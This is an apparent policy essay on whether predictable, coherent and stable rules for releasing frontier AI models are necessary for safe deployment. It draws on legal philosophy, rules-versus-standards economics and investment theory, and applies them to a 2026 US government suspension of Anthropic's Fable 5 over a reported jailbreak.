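# Predictable and coherent AI safety rules: what they require and whether safe deployment depends on them

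## What does it mean for AI release rules to be predictable and coherent?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI in much the same way. A company deploys such a model when it makes it available to a few selected partners or to the public. Companies and governments have begun to write rules for deployment. A common argument in AI policy is that companies can release powerful models safely only if they and their regulators know in advance which rules apply, who decides and what happens if someone breaks them.

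The rules exist because some AI capabilities are dangerous when misused. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that in April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. People can use that ability to repair software or to break into it. Developers therefore add safeguards, which make a model harder to misuse. A typical safeguard is a classifier that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones, and a jailbreak is a technique for getting past a safeguard. Company policies and laws can also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards. One threshold might be the point where a model gives a novice real help in building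 a biological weapon.

Several authorities can hold a model back or pull it from use, and a developer that sells worldwide has to account for all of them. The developer decides first. The leading companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they test for and what they will do when those appear. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to write and publish such frameworks. CSIS notes that none of the three laws requires developers to shut down a dangerous model, although an earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have. A national government can act more abruptly. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company restrict,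 withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

### Foreseeing the rule, the decision and the change

Predictability is how well an informed party can foresee which rules will apply, how officials will apply them and when they may change. A developer may be able to foresee some of these but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1944 that government should follow rules that let people "foresee with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers".

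The most basic requirement is that developers can know what the rule is. Ávila's *Static dimension*, a chapter on legal certainty, describes an ideal of "knowability", under which citizens can access the law and have the means to understand it. A release rule falls short of this ideal if its threshold is secret, or if the only guidance is a speech by an official.

A company may know the text of a rule and still not know how officials will apply it to a particular model. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, argues in *Principles for Good Financial Regulators* that in virtually all circumstances people should be able to predict how a regulation works out without resorting to experts or the courts. No rule about frontier models could meet that standard literally, because measuring what a model can do takes expertise. Still, a company can predict the outcome much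 better if it needs an engineer to run a known test than if it needs a former official to guess how the agency will interpret the result.

Predictability also depends on whether a rule will last. Companies plan a model many months before they release it, and the law may change in that time. For example, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a rule that is easy to understand and, once an incident has plainly happened, easy to apply. But a December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would preempt (override) them. A developer could therefore be nearly certain what the Act requires but quite unsure whether it will still apply in two years.

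Rules can also be predictable to some people and not to others. *Legal Certainty and the Commitments of Predictability (Part III)* argues that appeals to predictability stay superficial until someone specifies who is predicting, in what context and by what method. A large laboratory that talks to officials every week may foresee decisions that would surprise a start-up. Such a regime is predictable for insiders, but that falls well short of what most people mean by "predictable".

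### Coherence and stability

Rules from different authorities are coherent to the extent that people can obey them all together and their aims are compatible. Rules are stable if they stay the same long enough for people to plan by them, or change only by a known procedure. Legal theorists often use "coherence" more narrowly. In *The Governing Idea of the Rule of Law*, Kristjánsson calls a law coherent if it does not contradict other laws. The UK Government's *Principles for Economic Regulation* use the wider sense, and list greater coherence across policies as an aim separate from stable and predictable frameworks.

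Much of what people call a patchwork of AI laws is coherent in the strict sense that a developer can obey one law without breaking another. RAISE sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while the deadlines in California's S.B. 53 and the EU's code of practice vary with the severity of the incident. A developer can comply with all of them by working to the shortest deadline that applies, though this adds paperwork. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any current US state law, so a developer may have duties for a model under EU law and none for the same model under New York law. The dispute between the federal government and the states looks more serious because their aims conflict. State legislatures want these duties in force, while the federal administration has been trying to remove state laws it considers burdensome.

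Predictability, coherence and stability can each exist without the others. Some invented cases:

- A statute has forbidden "unreasonably dangerous" models for twenty years, and no court has ever interpreted it. The law is stable, and nobody can predict how it applies.
- Two parties alternate in power, and each has promised to scrap the other's AI rules by decree on its first day in office. Everyone sees the change coming, so the rules are fairly predictable and not at all stable.
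- A single minister decides every question about AI on impulse. No authorities conflict, because there is only one, but developers can foresee nothing.
- One agency has long required developers to publish all their results on dangerous capabilities, and another has for just as long forbidden it. Both rules are clear and old. No developer can obey both.

### Fuller's requirements and Raz's knife

Legal philosophers have worked for decades on what makes rules usable by the people who must obey them. Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) imagines a king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Each failure implies a requirement that rules should meet. The examples on the right are invented.

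| Requirement | What it demands | A release rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Officials decide by rules, not case by case | An agency rules on each model with no stated test |
| Publicity | People can read the rules that bind them | Only officials may see the capability threshold |
| Prospectivity | Rules govern later conduct only | A fine for last year's release, lawful at the time |
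| Clarity | People can understand the rules | A ban on "unsafe" models, with no definition |
| Consistency | Rules do not contradict each other | Duties both to publish test results and to keep them secret |
| Possibility of compliance | People are able to do what the rules demand | A duty to prove that no jailbreak will ever work |
| Constancy | Rules do not change too often to follow | A new threshold every month |
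| Congruence | Officials act as the announced rules provide | A promised 30-day review that routinely takes 200 |

Congruence is the hardest of these for a developer to check, because the evidence for it is in the record of decisions, not the text of the law. Publicity matters because officials can apply a rule that developers have never seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws both impose duties on citizens and instruct officials what to do about breaches. A secret threshold can still guide officials well, so an agency may think its system is working while developers have had no notice of what it expects.

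The requirement that rules be general is hard to apply in a field with so few companies, because almost any order will concern one named model. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that particular orders are acceptable so long as "open and relatively stable general rules" guide how they are made. On that view, an order stopping one model is acceptable if it applies a rule, test or procedure published beforehand, and ad hoc if it does not. Fuller also accepted that some tasks of government call for what he termed managerial direction rather than general rules. Someone could argue that regulating frontier AI is such a task, because there are few firms and the technology moves fast. The counter-argument is that the risk of favouring one company is unusually high when a regulator deals with only five, and general rules protect against that.

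A predictable and coherent rule can still be a bad one. Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife effective whether its owner means well or ill. McIlwaine (2016), in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law*, quotes Raz's claim that an undemocratic system resting on racial segregation and religious persecution may in principle meet the requirements of the rule of law better than the enlightened Western democracies do. South Africa under apartheid was a real example. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* reproduces remarks by Arthur Chaskalson, a former chief justice there, who said that the apartheid government's laws were "clear; publicized, and stable" and that judges upheld them.

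Some jurists reject Raz's conclusion. The English judge Tom Bingham wanted the definition of the rule of law to include human rights, so that a state persecuting its people under carefully drafted statutes would not count as observing it. Fuller thought that legality somewhat encourages justice, because even perverted regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into public law. Raz later moved partly towards this view. The legal blog Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) quotes his later account, in which the rule of law tends to ensure that government acts with the manifest intention of serving the governed.

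For AI releases, we need only the modest part of Raz's claim, which is hard to dispute. A capability threshold can be public, clear and constant, and still be far too high. In 1774 Lord Mansfield said of commercial dealings that "it is of more consequence that a rule should be certain" than which way it is settled. That seems right for many commercial disputes, since merchants can set their prices around either rule. It does not apply to a threshold for help with biological weapons, because a threshold set in the wrong place could lead to deaths however certain it is.

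### Rules, standards and principles

When lawmakers write a rule, such as a numerical speed limit, they fix what it requires in advance. A standard, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to work that out later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to gather the information and settle the details beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court or agency that later judges what they did.

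A rule is cheaper than a standard when *n* × *s* is greater than *R*, where *R* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* is the extra cost of each use of the standard, and *n* is the number of uses. Suppose a detailed test of hacking ability costs $10 million more to write than the phrase "reasonable care", and each release under the phrase costs $500,000 more in legal and technical argument. The test breaks even after 20 releases. If new attack methods make it obsolete after 12, the phrase would have been cheaper, because the extra argument would have cost only $6 million. Rules are therefore better suited to situations that recur often in the same form, and standards to rare or fast-changing ones.

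Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard that is given content only after they act. For a safety regime, this may matter more than the cost of drafting the rules. But rules fit individual cases less exactly than standards do. A line drawn at a test score will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Kaplow treats these points as separate from how detailed a rule is, since developers can know a rule in advance whether it is a single number or a hundred pages long.

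*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that a standard lets the regulator watch what firms do, infer what precautions cost them and set a more fitting requirement. The drawback is that firms that guess wrong must adjust later. Firms that are large relative to the market will also behave strategically to influence where the standard ends up, which they cannot do with a rule once it is fixed. Frontier AI has a few very large firms, so strategic behaviour is probably a greater danger there than in most industries.

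Principles are more general still. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from principles, such as that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", to rules, such as that developers must evaluate those systems by a named protocol. They argue that rules offer more certainty and are easier to enforce, while principles are more adaptable. They recommend that regulators of frontier AI start closer to the principles end.

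Moving towards principles gives officials or companies more discretion, meaning the freedom to decide cases that the rules leave to them. Hayek and the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey regarded official discretion as little better than arbitrary power. The administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis replied in 1969 that modern government cannot do without it, that it lets officials do justice in individual cases, and that legislation can authorise and structure it. Davis seems to be right about AI, since no drafter can list every dangerous thing a future model might do. The practical issue is how much the law structures that discretion, by requiring officials to hear the developer and give reasons, and by allowing a court to review their decisions.

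### What developers and regulators each need to foresee

A developer mostly needs lead time, known tests and known remedies. Lead time lets it plan a release around a review instead of learning about the review a week before launch. If it knows the tests, it can run them during training, while the model is still easier to change. Of the three, discussions most often skip remedies. A company whose model fails a test needs to know whether it may add a safeguard and try again, may release the model to a smaller group, or must shelve it. A company whose model is already in use needs to know what could lead to a recall and how it could restore access.

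Regulators need predictability too. Without advance notice of a model, an agency can't examine it until millions of people are already using it. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Regulators also need evidence that is comparable across developers. Illinois requires evaluation by a third party, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used one. An agency will struggle to treat two companies alike if one submits an outside audit and the other describes its own testing.

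An agency's decisions must also withstand review in court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the procedural side of the rule of law includes an impartial tribunal, a chance to contest the evidence, and reasons that respond to the arguments. An official who applied a published test and recorded the result can show both to a judge. The same is true in emergencies, for which legislators can define special powers in advance. This makes emergencies more predictable, but the encyclopedia also notes the risk that the looser emergency rules will spread into ordinary times.

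### One model under four regimes

Suppose a company has built a model named Kestrel and wants to release it to the public. In a trial on 100 simulated corporate networks, Kestrel breaks into 30 without human help. Its safeguards stop 97% of testers' jailbreak attempts.

Under a strict published rule, a company may release a model that breaks into more than 20 of the 100 networks only if its safeguards stop at least 99% of jailbreaks. The agency must answer within 30 days, and a company that fails may improve its safeguards and apply again. Kestrel fails. The company knew it would, because it ran the same trial two months earlier, and it already has a team working on the classifier.

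A lax published rule can have the same trial, deadline and right to reapply, but set the limit at 60 networks. Under this rule, Kestrel is released on the planned day, which the company foresaw just as clearly. If a model that can enter 30 networks can in fact cripple hospitals, the rule has allowed a serious danger through an orderly process, and it will do so again for the next model, which enters 50.

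If a standard replaced the numbers, developers would have to take "reasonable care to prevent serious misuse", and a court would decide afterwards whether they had. The company's own lawyers could disagree about whether 97 in 100 is reasonable. A cautious company might hold Kestrel back for three months while a bolder rival with the same results releases at once. The standard would become clearer after several judgments, as common law does, but the first companies taken to court would bear the burden of settling what it means for everyone else. A very large developer might even release at 97 to try to make that the accepted level, as Kotowski and colleagues predict.

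Under unreviewable discretion, an official may permit or forbid any model without giving reasons, and nobody can appeal. Kestrel might be released on Monday and withdrawn on Thursday. The official may be right to withdraw it, perhaps because the 30 networks include the type that power stations use, which no written test took into account. The main argument for discretion is that it lets officials respond to the unexpected in this way. But the next developer learns nothing from the decision, and outsiders cannot tell good judgment from favouritism or panic. A duty to give reasons and a right of appeal would keep much of the flexibility and remove some of the guesswork.

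The predictability of a regime does not tell anyone how much it allows. The company could predict the outcome for Kestrel equally well under the strict rule and the lax one, even though the outcomes were opposite. A ban on models above a certain size would be among the easiest rules to foresee. An official with unlimited discretion might approve every model, but companies could not rely on that continuing. When a company asks for "clear rules", it may want a limit it can see in advance or one that is easy to meet. A fair way to find out is to ask whether it would still want the published rule with the limit at 20 networks.

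## Why might unstable or ad hoc rules make AI deployment less safe?

People who call unpredictable rules dangerous are usually making several smaller claims at once. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts the conclusion flatly: a safety approach that "lacks predictability and equal treatment will fail". Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

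1. Safety work is expensive, slow to produce and hard to undo.
2. A company that doubts which standard will apply has a reason to put that work off.
3. If a reported flaw can bring an arbitrary ban, people will report fewer flaws.
4. If officials treat companies unequally, lobbying and hurrying pay better than care.
5. A sudden ban takes the model away from people who were using it for defence.
6. Companies do not believe the promises of a government that improvises, so it cannot solve these problems by announcing good intentions.

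The claim about delay depends on the claim about cost. Any of the other claims could be wrong without undermining the rest, so the argument may well be partly right.

### What safety work costs

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launching Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which it says has real drawbacks with customers.

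Safety work also competes with capability work for compute and time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast AI should advance, treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces danger and that developers build with the same compute that makes models more capable. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

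A company cannot recover the hours and compute it spends on safety work, but it may be able to reuse the results. A classifier that screens for hacking requests is useful under almost any rule about hacking. A report in one agency's format, or a test that only one regulator recognises, is of little use elsewhere. Some safety work is therefore much less reversible than other work, which matters a lot for the argument about delay.

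Some safety work can be done quickly. After the US government's order of June 12, 2026 took Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks, and it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Safeguards therefore don't always need long notice. But the team already had working classifiers, and building the new one so quickly meant that it flagged more harmless coding requests. Fixing one known vulnerability seems to take weeks, while finding out how a new model fails or securing its weights against theft takes longer. Advance notice of the rules would help most with this longer work.

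### Why doubt can make waiting worthwhile

*Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out a theory of investments that a firm can postpone but cannot undo. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to wait for better information, so it should count the value of that chance as part of the cost. Business schools used to teach a rule that left this value out, which was to invest whenever the expected return exceeds the cost.

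*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the point with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $386 in today's money, so the option to wait is worth $86. Such effects can be large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

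The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about a rule. Suppose a safeguard costs 100 to build. It is worth 150 to the company if the government adopts rule A, which requires it, and nothing under any other rule. The company puts the probability of rule A at 0.8.

- If it builds now, it expects 0.8 × 150 − 100 = 20.
- If it waits for the decision, it builds only when rule A wins, and then gains 50. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 50 = 36, where 0.9 is the discount for getting the gain later.

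The company waits, even though building now would have been profitable. It would stop waiting at the probability *p* where the two options are worth the same. Solving 150*p* − 100 = 45*p* gives *p* = 100/105, or about 0.95. If the company had to build now or never, it would build at any probability above two-thirds. Between 0.67 and 0.95, the company holds off on the safeguard only because it can wait for an answer.

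A subsidy would be an expensive way to fix this. If the company could claim it whenever it built the safeguard, the government would have to offer more than 57, over half the safeguard's cost, to make building now better than waiting. A believable commitment to rule A would have the same effect at no cost. Pindyck makes a similar point about economic policy, where stability and credibility may do more for investment than tax incentives.

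The example depends on its assumptions, though, and several of them are doubtful for AI:

- **Reuse.** If the safeguard is worth more than 80 under the other rule, the company builds at once. Good classifiers probably pass that test, while paperwork for a particular regulator does not.
- **Rivals.** Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when delay is costly, for instance because a competitor may get there first. If waiting cut the value of the gain by 60% instead of 10%, waiting would be worth only 16, and the company would build now.
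- **A date to wait for.** Waiting pays only if the company will learn something. Under a government that never settles on a rule, the company might as well build at 0.8. The theory fits a bill pending in Congress better than it fits permanent improvisation, although permanent improvisation also makes it less likely that rule A would last long enough to be worth 150.

A delay's effect on safety depends on what the company does with its model while it waits. Holding the model back denies users some benefits but puts nobody in more danger. The delay makes deployment less safe if the company releases the model with weaker safeguards. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer expect arbitrary controls to make companies "slow-walk" new models. That would hurt innovation, but it doesn't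 by itself show that ad hoc rules are unsafe.

Companies may also build safeguards for reasons unrelated to regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of the AI supply chain in which businesses that build on a developer's AI system bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. In this model, competition among those businesses generally raises the developer's investment in safety. These customers care about leaks and embarrassing failures, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the same system to attack a power station, the kind of harm that release rules mostly target.

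The theory of waiting gives good reason to expect some delay, especially in safety work tailored to one rule, but it does not predict how much. Pindyck called the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing" in 1990, and economists have since looked for such delays in industries such as drugs, medical devices and energy.

### Whether people will report flaws

Developers and regulators learn about many jailbreaks from outsiders, and regulators learn about others only if the developer tells them. Whether outsiders and developers report a jailbreak depends on what they expect to happen afterwards.

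Suppose a developer's own testers find a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a single minor behaviour. Telling the government would bring technical help worth $2 million. But officials have published no scale of severity, and the developer sees a 2% chance that they will respond with a ban costing $500 million. The expected loss from a ban is $10 million, more than the help is worth, so the developer says nothing. If the government had ruled out bans for narrow jailbreaks, the developer would have reported it. The government could also get the report by penalising silence, if the expected penalty were more than $8 million. A duty to report can therefore offset some of the harm that erratic bans do.

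Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes a fear among outside researchers that the government was creating "unwritten rules" for AI security research. It also reports that officials cast a respected researcher whom Anthropic had asked to assess the jailbreak report as a "radical Democrat". A researcher who expects such attention, or who relies on the model for work, may decide that a finding isn't worth the trouble.

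Anthropic's response to the ban does not fit the prediction very well. It promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and opened a programme through which outside researchers could submit new ones. This may reflect Anthropic's position more than incentives in general, because it made the promises as the government was lifting the controls, and it gets to judge which jailbreaks are "significant". Erratic bans may even lead companies to report more flaws in each other's models, since they have a strong motive to search for them if a phone call can take a competitor's product off the market. Some of those reports would be useful, but a regulator that depends on them will hear a lot about models whose makers have hostile competitors and less about the flaws that companies find in their own models.

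The claim about reporting is plausible but rests mostly on prediction. Researchers could test it fairly easily by comparing how many flaws developers disclose, and how quickly, before and after an unexplained ban.

### Lobbying and haste

Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but drew a very different response from the government. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after Anthropic sought limits on how the military could use its models. CyberScoop quotes Senator Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order "or something else".

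Treating AI models differently can be fair. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. An official could reasonably worry more about a jailbreak of Fable 5 than about the same jailbreak of a weaker system. But officials had published no test, so outsiders could not tell whether this concern explained the different treatment. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes this complaint, although its author accepts that a licensing regime might be necessary.

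Unstable or ad hoc rules can make deployment less safe by changing how companies spend their money. An executive with an extra million dollars can spend it on better safeguards or on better relations with officials. Under a published test, only the safeguards help the model pass. When decisions depend on relationships, lobbying may be the better investment, but it doesn't make the company any safer. Companies also lobby over published rules, but mostly while the government is drafting them, when rivals and critics can object, and the result applies to everyone. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which makes being out of favour riskier.

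The argument that ad hoc rules make companies rush is weaker. A company might release a model early to get ahead of tighter rules, or because it expects officials to hesitate to ban something that millions of people already use. But Chilson and Thierer predict that arbitrary controls will slow releases. Both predictions could be right about different companies: one that expects protection once it has enough users will hurry, while one that expects officials to single it out will hold back. If so, ad hoc rules restrain the companies that officials dislike, and there is no reason to think those are the dangerous ones.

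### What defenders lose

Security teams use frontier models to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do. When the government took Anthropic's models offline, security leaders from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos signed an open letter arguing that the move hurt defenders more than attackers, as summarised in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Attackers can use open-source models, foreign models or older techniques, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, while defenders at law-abiding companies have fewer alternatives.

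Critics of the ban argued that the jailbreak was no special threat because other models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If so, defenders could have switched to those models and lost little, which weakens the argument that the ban hurt them. That argument is stronger for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave to a small group of trusted partners, because those partners lost abilities they could not get elsewhere. The Next Web also relays a report that some signatories had spent April warning about the dangers of Mythos. Those warnings are consistent with opposing the ban, since a tool can be too dangerous for the public and still valuable to people who guard networks, but they do suggest that a well-designed restriction would have treated the two groups differently.

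Most of this harm comes from suddenness rather than unpredictability. A published rule could also allow officials to recall a model within an hour, and defenders would lose it just as fast. But the rule can let them prepare. A hospital that knows a recall is possible, and what could cause one, can keep a second model ready or ask for an exemption in advance. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes customers who had no such warning.

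### Why companies may not believe a government's promises

Officials might accept all of these criticisms and promise to be consistent from now on. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a reason to doubt such promises even when the officials are honest and well informed. Until then, as Fischer explains, economists saw no strong general case for rules. Discretion seemed at least as good, because an official who had it could always choose whatever a good rule would have required.

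Kydland and Prescott saw that people act on what they expect the government to do later, so companies' behaviour today depends partly on tomorrow's policy. By the time an official sets that policy, the companies have already acted. An official who is free to choose will pick the best policy for the situation as it stands, ignoring how the expectation of that policy affected what companies did earlier. As a result, a series of decisions that are each the best at the time produces a worse result than a rule the government could not abandon. The two approaches give the same result only if companies do not react to expected policy, or if their reactions do not affect the outcome. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that this finding was surprising because it holds even in a society where everyone has the same tastes.

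Kydland and Prescott give the example of a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not pay for dams there. People build anyway, because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist. Patents, another of their examples, show the reverse problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most if anyone may copy it, but if inventors expected the government to allow copying, they would have little reason to invent.

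Both problems can arise with AI. A developer may expect officials to leave a popular model alone because hospitals and banks depend on it, which gives the developer a reason to spread the model widely before anyone examines it closely, like the people who build on the flood plain. Another developer may expect officials to ban a model after any alarming headline, whatever tests the model has passed. Like the inventor, that developer would pay for the tests and could still lose the reward.

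A government's record affects what companies expect from it. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares US policy in 2026 to an imaginary country where drugs are almost unregulated until the government bans one indefinitely over a side effect, moving within weeks from "implausibly laissez-faire" to "incomprehensibly strict". The Council on Foreign Relations blames the lack of a federal AI law, which leaves the government with "ad hoc legal contortions" whenever it wants to act. Threats lose force in the same way promises do. Transformer reports an official's account that the administration asked Anthropic to pause a release, without success. A company that receives an informal request with no stated consequence has to guess whether it is advice or an order.

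Binding the government is also risky, because no drafter can foresee every danger and a bad rule may keep the government from preventing a disaster. But a commitment need not fix every decision in advance. Kydland and Prescott allow for policies that depend on facts nobody knows yet. A government could commit to who decides, what evidence they must consider and how long an emergency ban can last, while leaving the decision itself open. Some outcomes would still be unpredictable, but officials would find it harder to give in to the pressure of the moment, which is the problem that Kydland and Prescott identified.

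### Uncertainty can also make companies more careful

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that doubt can make companies do more just as easily as it can make them do less. The argument so far has assumed only that they do less. Craswell and Calfee published the analysis in a journal the next year as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

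In their model, a company chooses how much risk *x* to impose on other people. The expected harm is *L*(*x*). The company does not know exactly where a court will draw the line, but the more risk it takes, the higher the probability *F*(*x*) that the court will find it liable and make it pay for the harm. Its expected bill is *F*(*x*) × *L*(*x*), and this gives it two opposing incentives. It may escape liability altogether, which tempts it to take too much risk. But each extra bit of care also lowers its chance of having to pay anything, which can lead it to take too little. At the level of risk that is best for society, *x*\*, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is

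[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] × *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) × *L*(*x*\*),

where the marks (′) mean the rate of increase as risk rises. If the result is positive, the company under-complies. If it is negative, the company over-complies. The outcome depends heavily on the penalty for a slight breach. When a company that barely crosses the line has to pay for all the harm, over-compliance is possible. When it pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, the second term disappears and only under-compliance is left.

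An invented example shows the effect. A company can build safeguards that block 95%, 97% or 99% of jailbreaks, at a cost of 0, 4 or 12 respectively. It either knows that the legal minimum is 96% or knows only that the minimum is equally likely to be 94%, 96% or 98%. The table gives the cost of the safeguards plus the expected penalty, with the company's best choice in bold.

| Jailbreaks blocked | Known minimum, penalty 30 | Known minimum, penalty 9 | Uncertain minimum, penalty 30 | Uncertain minimum, penalty 9 |
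|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 9 | 20 | **6** |
| 97% | **4** | **4** | 14 | 7 |
| 99% | 12 | 12 | **12** | 12 |

When the company knows the minimum, it chooses 97% under either penalty. When it does not know the minimum, a heavy penalty leads it to choose 99% and a light one leads it to choose 95%.

The June order looks like an example of the heavy penalty, since it led to a worldwide shutdown over what Anthropic described as a narrow flaw. Calfee and Craswell's model would predict over-compliance, and there are signs of it. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests than the old one. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, security executive Katie Moussouris argues that every US developer is now under pressure to adopt over-sensitive safeguards so that officials do not single it out. Axios reports a fear that companies will go further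 and remove abilities that defenders need.

In this case, an ad hoc decision appears to have made safeguards stricter, which is a serious problem for the view that uncertainty simply weakens them. It is less clear that stricter safeguards are safer. A classifier that blocks ordinary debugging leaves bugs unfixed, which attackers can exploit with other tools. Moussouris gives an older example. In the 1990s the US treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption, which attackers exploited. Frightened companies may also concentrate on whatever officials punished last. A ban over a hacking jailbreak gives a developer much more reason to improve its hacking classifier than to look for a danger that no official has mentioned.

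Calfee and Craswell's result is that uncertain rules do not reliably make companies either more or less careful. Under such rules, a company's level of care depends less on how careful it ought to be and more on the size of the likely penalty.

### Companies that stop at the line

Clear rules have the opposite weakness. In the table, a company that knows the minimum is 96% goes to 97% and stops. If the danger calls for 99%, the public would be safer with the vague rule and the heavy penalty. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) raises the related concern that a weak minimum can backfire. In its model, a regulator announces minimum levels of safety, then a general-purpose developer decides how much to invest, followed by the specialists who adapt its technology.

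If the regulator knows that 99% is the right threshold, it can publish that number. With new technology, it often does not know. A vague rule then creates a crude safety margin, because companies unsure of the exact limit stay well within it. But they do so only if they fear the penalty, and the size of the margin is unrelated to the size of the danger. A regulator could get a better margin by publishing a threshold stricter than its best estimate.

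Companies can also learn to pass a test without making their systems safer, by training their safeguards on the exact attacks it contains. To guard against this, a regulator can tell developers what ability it will measure and what score they need but keep the attacks secret, as school examiners do with exam questions.

### Whether clear rules mainly help big companies

Large companies often ask for clear rules for reasons that have little to do with safety. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that sophisticated corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. Their explanation is that uncertainty can cost a company money even if it doesn't mind risk. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), this happens when enforcement is targeted, meaning that bigger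 departures from the law are more likely to attract it.

A developer's own testimony is weak evidence that predictable rules make deployment safer, because a company that loses money from uncertainty would ask for predictability whether or not it made anyone safer. After the June order, Anthropic called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. That may be good policy, but it is also what a large company in its position would want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that calling for regulation leads people to accuse the company of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

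The worry about small companies is strongest when the rules are expensive to follow. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue will barely notice, while a start-up with $30 million will probably close or sell itself. But predictable rules don't have to be expensive for small companies. A rule can be clear and cheap to follow, or it can exempt small developers by applying only to models above a certain level of capability.

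Improvised rules also favour large companies over small ones. A start-up has no one who can phone a cabinet secretary, and it may not survive even a few weeks without its main product. In reply to people who fear that companies would capture a new AI agency, Rasser argues that a system in which officials act on one company's unvalidated claims about another company's model is already captured. If so, doing without formal rules does not prevent capture. A new agency might still be captured too, and Rasser accepts that insulating it from pressure is the main challenge in designing one.

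### Helpful or necessary?

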